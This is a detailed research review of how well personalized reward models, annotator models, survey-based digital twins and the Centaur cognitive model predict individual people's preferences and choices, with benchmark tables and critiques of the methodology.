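A null result could mean that the personal preferences aren't there or that the method can't find them. To check, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 raters with known likes and dislikes and had them all judge the same pool of responses. On 37% of the distinct pairs, at least two raters had opposite preferences. A single shared direction predicted the preferred response 52% of the time, compared with 91% for a rater's own direction, so the method can find personal preferences when they are strong and consistent.

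The researchers also added an artificial preference to the real PRISM embeddings. They removed any existing preference along one direction, then made one group of people favor that direction and the other group oppose it. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% without the added preference to 83% with it, and the method put 99% of people in the correct group. PRISM therefore has enough data per person to reveal a preference of that strength.

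But the planted preference was very strong. The weakest version added a signal half as long as the typical difference between two responses' embeddings. If natural differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, about 1/64 of their length would lie along any one direction, so the planted signal would be about 30 times larger than the natural difference along its direction. Real embeddings aren't that evenly spread, so this comparison is rough, but the control doesn't show that the method would detect a mild preference for shorter answers.

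Real preferences may also take a form that the method can't represent. Someone might want detailed answers about medicine and brief ones about cooking, but the method applies the same weights to every topic, so it can capture this only if the directions happen to encode the difference. The embeddings come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and that training may have discarded some of what people disagree about. Accuracy can also miss real improvements. If a personal term correctly moved a prediction from 90% to 70%, accuracy would stay the same because the predicted choice wouldn't change. Eldagla and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to what this method can recover from these data and embeddings.

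### Recent positive results

Ryan and colleagues tested their profiles on a benchmark they call PersonalRewardBench. It contains choices from Chatbot Arena and PRISM, filtered to keep prompts that seemed open to personal taste and pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. These results are for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Predictor | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
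| Judge shown examples of the person's choices | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Reward model trained on pooled choices | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with personal profiles | 72.2% | 64.0% |

The examples clearly helped the judge, but training on pooled choices helped much more. After that training, the profiles added less than a point, well within the margin of error. Some of the judge's improvement may not be personal, because one Arena user's choices also reflect what Arena users in general like. The profiles did contain some personal information, since the ones written by the 70B model matched the stated preferences of the person they described more often than they matched a random participant's. Giving the judge PRISM participants' demographic details instead resulted in 53.9% accuracy, no better than giving it nothing.

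Cai and colleagues' Meta Reward Modeling also gives each person a weighted sum of shared scores. It is trained to find starting weights that a single small adjustment can adapt to a new person, with extra emphasis on people who are hard to predict. It reached 65.3% on PRISM and 69.6% on the Reddit summaries, against 64.4% and 67.8% for the non-personalized model. Nearly half of this advantage came from using a newer base reward model; with the older one, the gains were 0.5 and 1.0 points. At least part of the gain probably comes from personalization, because the method's advantage for new people grew as they supplied more examples.

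*P-GenRM* (2026) reports larger gains on PersonalRewardBench, where its 8B version beat the previous best method by 2.77% on average and its 70B version by 1.99%. Combining repeated judgments, some based on the individual and some on typical groups of users, added another 2.99%. But P-GenRM writes out its reasoning before scoring, which could make it a better judge of responses in general, so the gains may not come from knowing more about each person. Giving it the wrong person's history and measuring the loss in accuracy would test this.

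Group preferences may be easier to learn than individual ones, since groups supply more data. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, reward models fitted to groups of workers matched those groups' preferences better than a single model shared by all workers did. But a model of a group still misses the differences among its members.

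### When the model is told what the person wants

Despite its similar name, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a separate benchmark. It tests whether reward models can apply a person's own criteria. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a different user, with a history of that user's earlier questions and a list of what they wanted from the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two responses to each question, one designed to meet the criteria and one designed to avoid them. The benchmark counts the first as preferred, but no user chose between the two.

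Human annotators rated the "preferred" responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 on the personal criteria and the others between 1.4 and 1.5. The researchers intended both sets to be equally good in other ways, but the preferred responses were also rated more helpful, averaging between 4.9 and 5.0, compared with between 4.3 and 4.6 for the others.

In the main test, models saw only the question and the responses, not the user's profile. The best score was 75.94%, on lifestyle questions, by the same Gemini model that had written the responses. Without the profile, a score this far above chance measures how often personal criteria coincide with what people generally like. For example, one criterion for a question about a workplace problem concerned communication with a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice anyway.

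When the researchers gave Gemini the user's profile and actual criteria, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. This shows that the pairs are consistent with the criteria and that a model can apply a person's criteria when it has them. It doesn't show that people are 98% predictable, because Gemini was checking responses against the same criteria it had used to write them.

Inferring the criteria from a person's history is harder. Adding the raw history to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into likely criteria reversed the loss and often raised accuracy above the original level. The researchers also fine-tuned five kinds of reward model with and without a summary of the user's history. The summary helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8B model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3B model. In all three subject areas, a 3B model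 without the summary was the most accurate, at between 69% and 71%.

### Predicting an individual's labels

Researchers in natural language processing have a longer history of modeling individual raters, usually people who label text as offensive, ironic or sarcastic. According to *Beyond Consensus*, a survey by Xu and Jurgens (2026), early models treated disagreement as error around one true label. Later models gave each rater a separate output, or an embedding learned from that rater's labels, much like the personal weights in a reward model.

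In the 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, teams predicted which label a particular annotator had given to a particular text (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). Lower scores in this table are better. The sarcasm and paraphrase scores are the average distance between the prediction and the annotator's answer, as a fraction of the scale. The other two scores are error rates.

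| Task | Annotators | Best team | Most common label | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How sarcastic is the reply? (1 to 6) | 872 | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.352 |
| Is the reply ironic? (yes or no) | 506 | 0.289 | 0.316 | 0.499 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (−5 to 5) | 4 | 0.080 | 0.362 | 0.367 |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 4 | 0.124 | 0.345 | 0.497 |

Unlike the average-answer baseline, the "most common label" baseline predicts the same label for every text, so a team could beat it by understanding the texts without knowing anything about the annotators. On irony, the best team was right 71% of the time and the baseline 68%, and no other team was significantly better than the baseline. The two tasks with the lowest errors had only four annotators, and the top teams also used those annotators' written explanations of their labels. Every annotator in the test data had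 also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict labels from new people.

An experiment with Opt-ICL, the overall winner, gives better evidence about which personal information helps. The model's predictions were much more accurate on every dataset when the prompt included the annotator's own earlier labels, but demographic details made almost no difference. Xu and Jurgens also cite findings that demographics often add little.

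Annotators' inconsistency limits how accurate such predictions can be. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which people contradicted their earlier answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If the irony annotators were equally inconsistent, a perfect model of each one would score between 75% and 85%, which is 4 to 14 points above the best team's 71%.

Past labels may help more here than in reward modeling because they show how a person uses the rating scale. Someone who finds sarcasm everywhere will tend to give any text a high sarcasm rating, and a few examples are enough to show this. A choice between two responses doesn't show whether a rater is generous or harsh, because both kinds of rater can prefer the same response. To predict where two people's choices will differ, a reward model has to learn what each of them likes, which is much harder to infer from a few examples.

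## How much of the accuracy comes from knowing the person rather than the question?

Researchers can measure a model's knowledge of individuals better with surveys than with chatbot votes, because they can ask each person hundreds of questions and later repeat some of them. Simulated respondents built from such surveys contain some information about the people they represent, but in four datasets, predicting the average answer for everyone would have been more accurate. Park and colleagues recently got a much better result, for reasons that are only partly clear.

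### The same people, two opposite conclusions

In *Database Report*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced Twin-2K-500, a public dataset for building digital twins. In early 2025, 2,058 American adults answered more than 500 questions over four sessions totaling almost two and a half hours. The questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. Participants also completed classic experiments on biased judgment and said whether they would buy 40 products at various prices. The last session repeated 88 questions from the experiments and the pricing survey.

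The researchers withheld those 88 questions, put each person's other answers into a prompt, and had GPT-4.1-mini predict the missing ones. They scored predictions on yes-or-no questions as right or wrong, and the rest by how close they were to the person's answer. The twins scored 71.7% and the participants' own retest scored 81.7%, which gives a normalized accuracy (retest) of about 88%. But random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% of the retest figure.

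Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to join 19 new experiments, and 1,784 did. The experiments measured 164 outcomes, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share an article on social media. Many of the materials were new, so the model was less likely to have read about the results. Each twin was GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier questions and answers. The researchers reported distance-based accuracy and the correlation across people within each outcome.

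| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation within each outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing, no model | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The accuracy is slightly higher than in the earlier test, but a correlation of about 0.20 means the twins' predictions distinguished poorly between people. (The correlation without personal information is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.) Using several hundred of a person's answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised accuracy by 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

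Accuracy can barely rise even when predictions get much better at telling people apart. When twins predicted how strongly participants felt a lack of control, giving them the full record instead of demographics raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only rose from 89.2% to 90.7%. The twins with the full record were much better at ranking people by how little control they felt, though their answers were hardly any closer to people's actual ratings.

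The new experiments might also have been harder to predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this by applying de-meaned R² to both sets of predictions. It was 5.3% on the original Twin-2K-500 questions and 4.4% on the new experiments, so the twins were almost as bad at telling people apart in the original study, which had reported the encouraging result. The two studies reached different conclusions mainly because they used different scores. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original accuracy test, the twins reached 89.0% of retest accuracy, while the average-answer baseline reached 92.6%.

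### The average answer won in all four datasets

Ahn and colleagues made the same comparison on two more datasets. One contains GPT-3's predictions of four political attitudes in the 2016 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. The other, SocSci210, is a collection of social science experiments. For it, they used a model fine-tuned on 170 of the studies and tested it on 40 held-out studies. The accuracy figures all depend on distance, but the details vary, so they are comparable only within a row.

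| Dataset | Simulated respondents | Average answer for everyone | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 new experiments | 75.8% | 76.9% | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 5.3% |
| ANES | 75.3% | 76.6% | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | 71.4% | 73.3% | 1.8% |

The baseline was ahead by 1.1 to 2.9 points. ANES has the highest de-meaned R² because GPT-3 did fairly well on party identification (19%) and ideology (21%). On patriotism, the de-meaned R² was 0.05%.

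A model can capture some differences between individuals and still be less accurate than a baseline that predicts the average answer, if it misjudges the question. On Twin-2K-500, people's answers typically differ from the item mean by about 26 points (one standard deviation) on a 0-to-100 scale, which is the baseline's error. Even with ideal scaling, predictions with a de-meaned R² of 5.3% could reduce that error by only 0.7 points. But the model's average prediction for an item missed the human average by about 11.5 points, which by the same measure adds more than 2 points of error. Part of the baseline's lead therefore comes from better information about the question, and the table alone doesn't show how much information about the person the models could have captured.

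Most earlier studies couldn't have shown this pattern. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated respondents, and only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer would have predicted those answers.

### Splitting one answer into its parts

The de-meaned R² could be low because the models lack information about people, or because people's departures from the average are mostly random. The repeated questions in Twin-2K-500 make it possible to distinguish between these explanations.

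Suppose Ines rates her support for a higher fuel tax at 80 out of 100, when the average answer is 55, so her deviation from the average is +25. Four weeks later she answers 70, and the average is still 55, so her deviation is +15. If she could answer many times without remembering her earlier answers, her answers would average 74. The stable signal in her deviation is therefore +19, and the rest is noise, +6 the first time and −4 the second.

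The stable signal also has two parts. Suppose Ines's stable answers across all the questions average 3 points above the item means. This general tendency to answer high is her person signal. The other 16 points are specific to the fuel tax and are her person-by-item signal.

| | First answer | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 55 | 55 |
| Person signal | +3 | +3 |
| Person-by-item signal | +16 | +16 |
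| Noise | +6 | −4 |
| Answer | 80 | 70 |

A prediction based only on the question would be 55. Taking Ines's general tendency into account as well would raise it to 58, and the best possible prediction is 74.

Two answers from one person aren't enough to work out the 74, but Ahn and colleagues had two answers from each of 2,057 people to dozens of items, so they could estimate how large each part typically is. Their statistical model treats whatever recurs on both occasions as stable, and treats the portion of this that also recurs across items as the person signal.

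| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Typical size on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 19 points |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 7 points |
| Noise | 38.8% | 16 points |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which is the highest de-meaned R² possible for these items. The model reached 5.3%, about 9% of that maximum, so noise explains less than half of what it missed.

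Memory and changes of mind can distort these shares. The mix of items also affects the split between the two stable parts. Most of the 49 items have little to do with each other, so a person's tendency to give high answers across all of them is unlikely to explain much. In a questionnaire that asked about shyness in ten different ways, that tendency would explain much more.

Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of each signal a predictor recovers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a third of the person signal but only a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answer to the same question, though noisy, recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. Much of the person-by-item signal that the model misses is therefore predictable in principle.

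For the 19 new experiments, the corresponding estimate is 9%. It is less certain because participants answered each item only once, so Ahn and colleagues had to assume that 61.2% of the variance was stable in these experiments too. If only 30% were stable, the model would have recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal.

### What a richer persona adds

With GPT-4.1 and random sampling turned off, de-meaned R² on the new experiments was 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with 14 demographic facts and 4.44% with the full survey record. Richer personas helped, but the demographic facts alone were enough for about half of the final score. No other model, prompt or setting in the released data exceeded 4.44%, and fine-tuning made the twins worse at recovering the person-by-item signal.

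Ahn and colleagues tested whether the survey records contained useful information that the language models had not used. They fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical method that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts about a person and keeps the weights small. For each item, they fitted the weights to some participants' answers, then predicted the answers of participants held out of the fitting.

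| | Language model | Ridge regression | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% | 61.2% |
| 19 new experiments | 4.4% | 9.0% | not measured |

The regression had the advantage of using other people's answers to determine which facts mattered for each item, while the language model had to rely on general knowledge. Still, the records evidently contained two to three times as much usable information as the language model extracted. That is a minimum, since a more flexible method than regression might find more. The gap between 15.4% and 61.2% could reflect information that the records contain in a complicated form or don't contain at all.

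The model's success also varied widely with the type of question. Ten of the Twin-2K-500 items asked people how strongly they supported particular policies, and another ten asked them to estimate what share of the public supported them. The other 29 came from experiments on judgment. The figures below are percentages of the variance in deviations within each set of items.

| Items | Person-by-item signal | Recovered by the model | Recovered by the person's earlier answer |
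|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for policies | 55.7 | 13.4 | 38.8 |
| Estimated public support | 33.9 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Judgment experiments | 49.7 | 0.4 | 25.6 |

The overall figure of one tenth is an average of about a quarter on people's own political opinions and almost zero on the judgment experiments. People had stable, distinctive answers to both kinds of question, so noise can't explain the difference.

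One likely reason is that the personas include party and ideology. A conservative may be far above average in support for one policy and far below average for another. These differences largely cancel out in the person signal, but ideology predicts both. Few facts in a persona would similarly help predict how risky someone thinks bicycles are. Alternatively, the personas may have included the relevant facts, but the model failed to connect them to the question. This suggests that an AI system trying to predict an overseer would benefit more from a record of the overseer's decisions in similar cases than from a long general biography.

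### Why did Park and colleagues get a better result?

Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 simulate 1,052 Americans using the transcript of a two-hour interview, answers to other survey questions, or both. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, their simulations clearly beat the most common answer:

| Predictor | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% |
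| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

A predictor that gives everyone the same answer to a question does best by choosing the most common one. The simulations' 13.5-point lead over that baseline must therefore come from information about the people. The lead covers two thirds of the gap between the baseline and the retest. With demographics alone, the simulations barely beat the baseline, so the conflict with Ahn and colleagues concerns only richer personas.

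Claude Opus 5.5 is much newer than the models that produced the Twin-2K-500 predictions, and that probably helped, but an older model also did better than always guessing the most common answer. Park and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-4.1, on the same participants. It scored 65.6% with interviews and 68.3% with interviews and survey answers, six and nine points better than that baseline. The prompts for GPT-4o also included notes that a model had written about each participant, so the two sets of results aren't a pure comparison of models.

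The General Social Survey results count only exact matches, whereas Ahn and colleagues' accuracy figures give credit for near misses, which narrows the differences between predictors. The average answer and the retest are 20 points apart on the General Social Survey but only 6 points apart on Twin-2K-500, so even a very good simulation could have beaten the average answer there by only a small margin.

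But the scoring rule probably doesn't explain why the twins were behind. If anything, Ahn and colleagues used a weak baseline for rating scales, because they used the mean, and the median does at least as well when the score is absolute distance. Park and colleagues also used distance to score predictions of the Big Five personality traits. Their simulations with interviews and survey answers had an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.65 for the average answer and 0.30 for the retest. Trait scores are easier to predict than single answers because averaging several questions cancels out much of the noise, but the result still shows that simulations can beat the average under this kind of score.

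**Overlap between the persona and the questions** is probably the most important difference. Some interview questions were almost identical to survey questions, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay. Park and colleagues searched 54,694 pairs of questions for duplicates and removed 27 survey questions from the test. The interview simulations would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4% if those questions had been kept.

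Removing duplicate questions still leaves some answers in the interview transcripts. According to Claude Opus 5.5's reading of 200 participants' transcripts, participants stated the answer to 10.5% of the remaining questions and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For example, someone who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has implied that they have no supervisor at work. The interviews helped most, relative to survey answers, on the questions that participants had most often answered in passing.

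The survey personas had a similar advantage. Park and colleagues withheld only the questions the model was predicting at the time, so closely related ones could stay in the prompt. When the model predicted someone's view of sex before marriage, for example, the prompt included that person's view of sex between teenagers. By the same labeling method, 54.8% of the answers to be predicted were stated or implied in the person's other survey answers.

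Inferring a person's answer from what they have said about related matters is a legitimate and useful skill, but it is easier than predicting how someone will respond to an unfamiliar experiment. Many of the General Social Survey questions also ask about facts, such as whether someone voted, that people are likely to mention when telling their life story. In their interviews, participants stated or implied the answers to 70% of the questions about facts and behavior, but only about a quarter of those about political and moral attitudes.

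The economic games in the same study support this explanation. The participants, the interviews and the model were the same, but the transcripts gave some basis for inferring a person's choice in only 5.5% of cases. The simulations had average errors between 0.27 and 0.29, and none was reliably better than predicting the average choice, which had an error of 0.28. Adding interviews or survey answers didn't help. This looks much like Ahn and colleagues' findings on the judgment experiments, where the personas also contained little obviously relevant information.

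### What overlap doesn't explain

When the interview transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, simulations that used it were still about 5 points more accurate than those that used only demographics. The model may have combined many weak hints, or the labeling may have missed some clear ones. Park and colleagues conclude that direct retrieval and inference don't account for the whole gain.

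It is also unclear why language models made better use of the survey answers in one study than in the other. Park and colleagues trained decision trees, another standard statistical method, on other participants' answers to each target question. Given demographics and the remaining survey answers, the trees scored 72.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 69.3% from survey answers without that training, so its lead over guessing the most common answer was about three quarters as large as the trees'. On Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini had only a third of the ridge regression's de-meaned R². These are different measures, so the comparison is rough. One possible explanation is that models learned which answers tend to go together from decades of published analyses of the General Social Survey. Much less would have been published about how a personality score relates to an answer in a new experiment.

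Models don't always predict individuals better than the average answer does on political questions either. On the four ANES items, the average answer was more accurate than GPT-3. GPT-3 is a very old model, and its average predictions were off by 2 to 13 points, which may be enough to explain the result.

The two studies differ in their questions, personas, models and scores, so comparing them can't show how much each difference contributes. Park and colleagues haven't released the interviews, but academic researchers can apply for access to the participants' survey answers from both sessions and every simulation's predictions. Those data would be enough to calculate de-meaned R² for the simulations and measure how much of the person-by-item signal they recovered.

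## How well do models predict people's choices in psychology experiments?

Participants in psychology experiments often make dozens or hundreds of similar choices in a row, so a model can use the early ones to predict the later ones. Language models trained on millions of such choices usually predict the next one better than the formulas psychologists have developed for particular tasks. But much of this success depends on seeing the same person's earlier choices in the same task. Adding a description of the person to the prompt has made almost no difference.

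### Predicting one choice at a time

In trial-by-trial prediction, a model reads a transcript of the session so far, including the instructions and the participant's earlier choices and their results. It then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Whatever the model predicts, the transcript continues with the participant's real choice, and the model predicts the next one.

The preprint *Centaur* (2024) shows part of a transcript in which a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, B and C, and tries to win as many points as possible. This table gives the three choices it shows and their results, with invented probabilities:

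| Trial | Choice | Points | Probability the model gave this choice | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | −8 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Average | | | | 0.42 |

At first the model has no basis for favoring either machine. After the participant loses 8 points on C, it predicts a switch to B, and after the participant loses no points on B, it predicts that they will stay there. Its average log loss is 0.42, which is better than the 0.69 it would get by giving each machine 50% every time. A model that gave each of the participant's actual choices a probability of about 65% would have the same average.

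### Centaur and the specialist models

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains 10.7 million choices that 60,092 participants made in 160 experiments, including gambling, memory and category-learning tasks. Fine-tuning trained Centaur to predict only the participants' choices, not the instructions or other text.

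The researchers made Centaur by fine-tuning Llama on data from 90% of the participants in each experiment, then tested it on the other 10%. On almost a million choices by these held-out participants, the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the fine-tuning and 0.56 for a collection of specialist cognitive models. Each specialist model is a formula for a particular kind of task. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialist models in all but one experiment.

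A model would score 0.44 if it gave each choice people actually made a probability of 64%, and 0.56 if it gave each a probability of 57%. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* also reports an accuracy of up to 64% for Centaur, but from a different test, in which Centaur took the role of a participant predicting how others would play economic games. It was right 64% of the time when the other players were human and 35% when they were artificial.

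The averages are hard to interpret because they mix tasks with different numbers of options. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) puts 34 experiments on a common scale, where 0 is random guessing and 1 is assigning 100% probability to every choice people made. Oh and Gobet reran Centaur but used the published scores for the specialist models.

| Type of task | Experiments | Centaur | Specialist models |
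|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Decisions, such as choices between gambles | 8 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Slot machines and similar tasks | 12 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Decisions with several stages | 5 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Learning categories or rules from examples | 3 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Other | 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| All | 34 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

Because people's choices are partly random, even a perfect model would score below 1. Centaur's lead is small on slot-machine tasks, which psychologists have modeled in detail for decades, and large on several other kinds of task.

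Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that the comparison also puts the specialist models at a disadvantage. Psychologists normally fit such a model to some of one person's choices and test it on the rest. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to everyone in the training data. The specialist models could still adjust to wins and losses during the session, but they used the same levels of caution and impatience for every participant. Centaur could detect such differences from the transcript.

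### New stories, new structures and new domains

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. Lower scores are better.

| Test experiment | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model | Blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt by magic carpet | Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Choice among three options | Structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
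| Law school admission questions | Domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | unclear |

The magic-carpet experiment has the same structure as one in the training data, in which participants travel by spaceship. Centaur's good score shows that it had not merely memorized the wording. In the three-option experiment, the specialist model used parameters fitted to a similar task with two options, so its poor score is stronger evidence against those parameters than against the theory. Three options was also a modest change for Centaur, which had trained on tasks with two options and on tasks with more than three.

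The law school questions are the hardest test, because the researchers kept all experiments on logical reasoning out of the training data. Fine-tuning clearly helped here too, but it is unclear how good the predictions were. Random guessing among five answers would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. But a grammar experiment from the same original study also asked participants to estimate their own performance, and if the logic experiment did too, there is no single score for guessing.

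Later evidence suggests that Centaur's gains from fine-tuning can extend to new tasks. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger dataset, Psych-201. Fine-tuning improved predictions by an average Cohen's *d* of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), compared with 0.20 for held-out participants in familiar experiments. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, and both values are small by the usual conventions in psychology.

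### Accuracy without the instructions

A model can predict many choices correctly without understanding the task. Suppose someone plays one slot machine 50 times, then switches to another for the next 50. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first, although it doesn't use the rewards and fails to predict the switch, the one interesting choice. Centaur's critics suspected that it had learned many such rules.

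Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the participant's choice history. Centaur still beat the specialist models when it had only the history. In other tasks, it fell behind them without the history.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) ran a similar test on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. One version of the prompt left out the instructions, and another kept only the participant's choices. A third replaced the instructions with a command to always answer J. Centaur beat the specialist models on all four tasks both without the instructions and with the command to answer J. With the choices alone, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues instead of understanding the instructions.

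But the specialist model was easy to beat on some of these tasks. In one, participants learned which trees to plant in two gardens. Oh and Gobet list a score of 0.91 for the specialist model on this task, where lower is better and blind guessing between the two options would have scored 0.69. On another of the four tasks, the specialist model scored 1.04, barely better than the 1.10 for guessing. Liu and Ding chose the tasks on which Centaur had done best. If that meant the tasks where it had the largest leads over the specialist models, they would tend to pick tasks where those models were poor.

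The misleading command is also an odd test of a model built to predict people. The transcripts came from participants who never received that command and often pressed other keys, so a good predictor should stop relying on it after a few trials. The result does show that Centaur doesn't follow instructions in its prompt, which could matter if a researcher changed the instructions to see how participants would react. But it doesn't show that Centaur ignores accurate instructions, and Liu and Ding found that it did best with the original prompt on every task. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute told Live Science that tests on four tasks don't refute the broader approach, though he thought they had shifted the burden of proof.

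### Masking what participants saw

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut explanation on more experiments and removed information in smaller steps. They divided each transcript into the instructions, the stimuli (what the participant saw), the feedback (the results of each choice) and the choice history. They then measured how much of a model's advantage over blind guessing remained after each removal. With *k* options,

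retention = (ln *k* − score after removal) ÷ (ln *k* − score with the full transcript)

where each score is a negative log-likelihood. Suppose a model scores 0.44 on a two-option task, where guessing scores 0.69. If removing the instructions worsens its score to 0.50, retention is 0.76. If its score worsens to 0.72, retention is −0.11, which means that the model would have done better by guessing.

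The results below are averages over 27 experiments and eight models. The masked version replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape" but kept its layout. The last two versions also cut the instructions to a list of the possible responses.

| What the model could read | Retention |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
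| Masked stimuli and feedback, with the choice history | −0.12 |
| Choice history only | −0.26 |

The models did only slightly worse without the instructions, as Liu and Ding had found, but they did worse than guessing without the content of the stimuli and feedback. Oh and Gobet attribute 75.7% of the total loss to masking this content, 12.5% to removing the instructions and 11.7% to removing the layout. They describe the masking as destroying 75.7% of what the models had learned. The effect appears even stronger in the table, since masking alone eliminated all of the models' remaining advantage over guessing.

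This is good evidence that the models normally use what participants saw and what happened after each choice. It is weaker evidence about how well a model could predict choices from choice history alone. A model that had lost useful information could still score 0 by giving each option an equal chance, so a negative score means that it put too much probability on options participants didn't choose. The models had trained only on full transcripts, so the unfamiliar prompts may have made their predictions worse. A model trained on choice histories alone might do considerably better than −0.26.

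Results also differ between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Oh and Gobet confirmed that choice history was enough for good predictions on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu had examined, so the earlier result was correct but not typical. They tested their own models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, instead of Centaur itself. These models learned from the same data as Centaur and predict held-out participants about as well, but they may not use the same information.

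Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In one experiment, participants repeatedly saw three objects and picked the odd one out. Each set was independent of the others, so their order shouldn't matter, and shuffling them barely changed the models' predictions. In another experiment, participants chose between money now and money later, and each offer depended on their previous answer. Here shuffling did change the predictions, as it should. A model that relied on the same sequential patterns in every experiment would probably not have shown this difference, although one experiment of each kind is a small sample.

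### Letting the model choose for itself

In trial-by-trial prediction, the model predicts each choice from what the participant really did before, so its earlier mistakes don't carry over. To simulate a participant from scratch, the model has to make a choice, take that choice and its result as input, and continue from there. The rule that always predicts a repeat is wrong about only one choice in 99 when it follows a real participant, but in a simulation it would stay with its first slot machine forever, without learning from the results.

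Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur behaved similarly to people when it made its own choices in simulated experiments. In the horizon task, participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines, then either one or six free choices. Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur also tried uncertain options about as often as people did. In another task, its simulated runs showed a mix of strategies similar to that of participants.

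Namazova and colleagues found larger differences when they looked at how behavior changed during the task. People with six free choices explore more at first, because they have time to use what they learn, and then settle on the better machine. Centaur's simulated choices didn't show this pattern, although Centaur was trained on the horizon task and predicted real participants about as well as a specialist model did. This doesn't contradict the similar point totals, since different sequences of choices can produce similar totals. It is harder to reconcile with the report of human-like exploration, but the two groups measured exploration differently.

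The clearest failure came in a task with two slot machines that paid out 80% and 20% of the time. After 50 trials, the probabilities swapped. Centaur adapted only weakly on average, and in some runs it kept choosing the machine that had stopped paying out often. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted better when it generated its own choices, even though its trial-by-trial predictions were worse than Centaur's. The reference choices in this task came from a simple learning formula, not human participants, but people also normally change machines some trials after such a swap.

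Centaur did worse than the specialist model at both predicting and simulating people on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. In this test, participants have to work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback and notice when it changes. Centaur stuck to old rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

These failures matter most to researchers who want to use simulated participants to plan experiments. An AI system that predicts a person's next decision normally has data on their previous ones, so trial-by-trial accuracy is more relevant there. But if the system has to plan many steps ahead without any new responses, its errors could build up in the same way.

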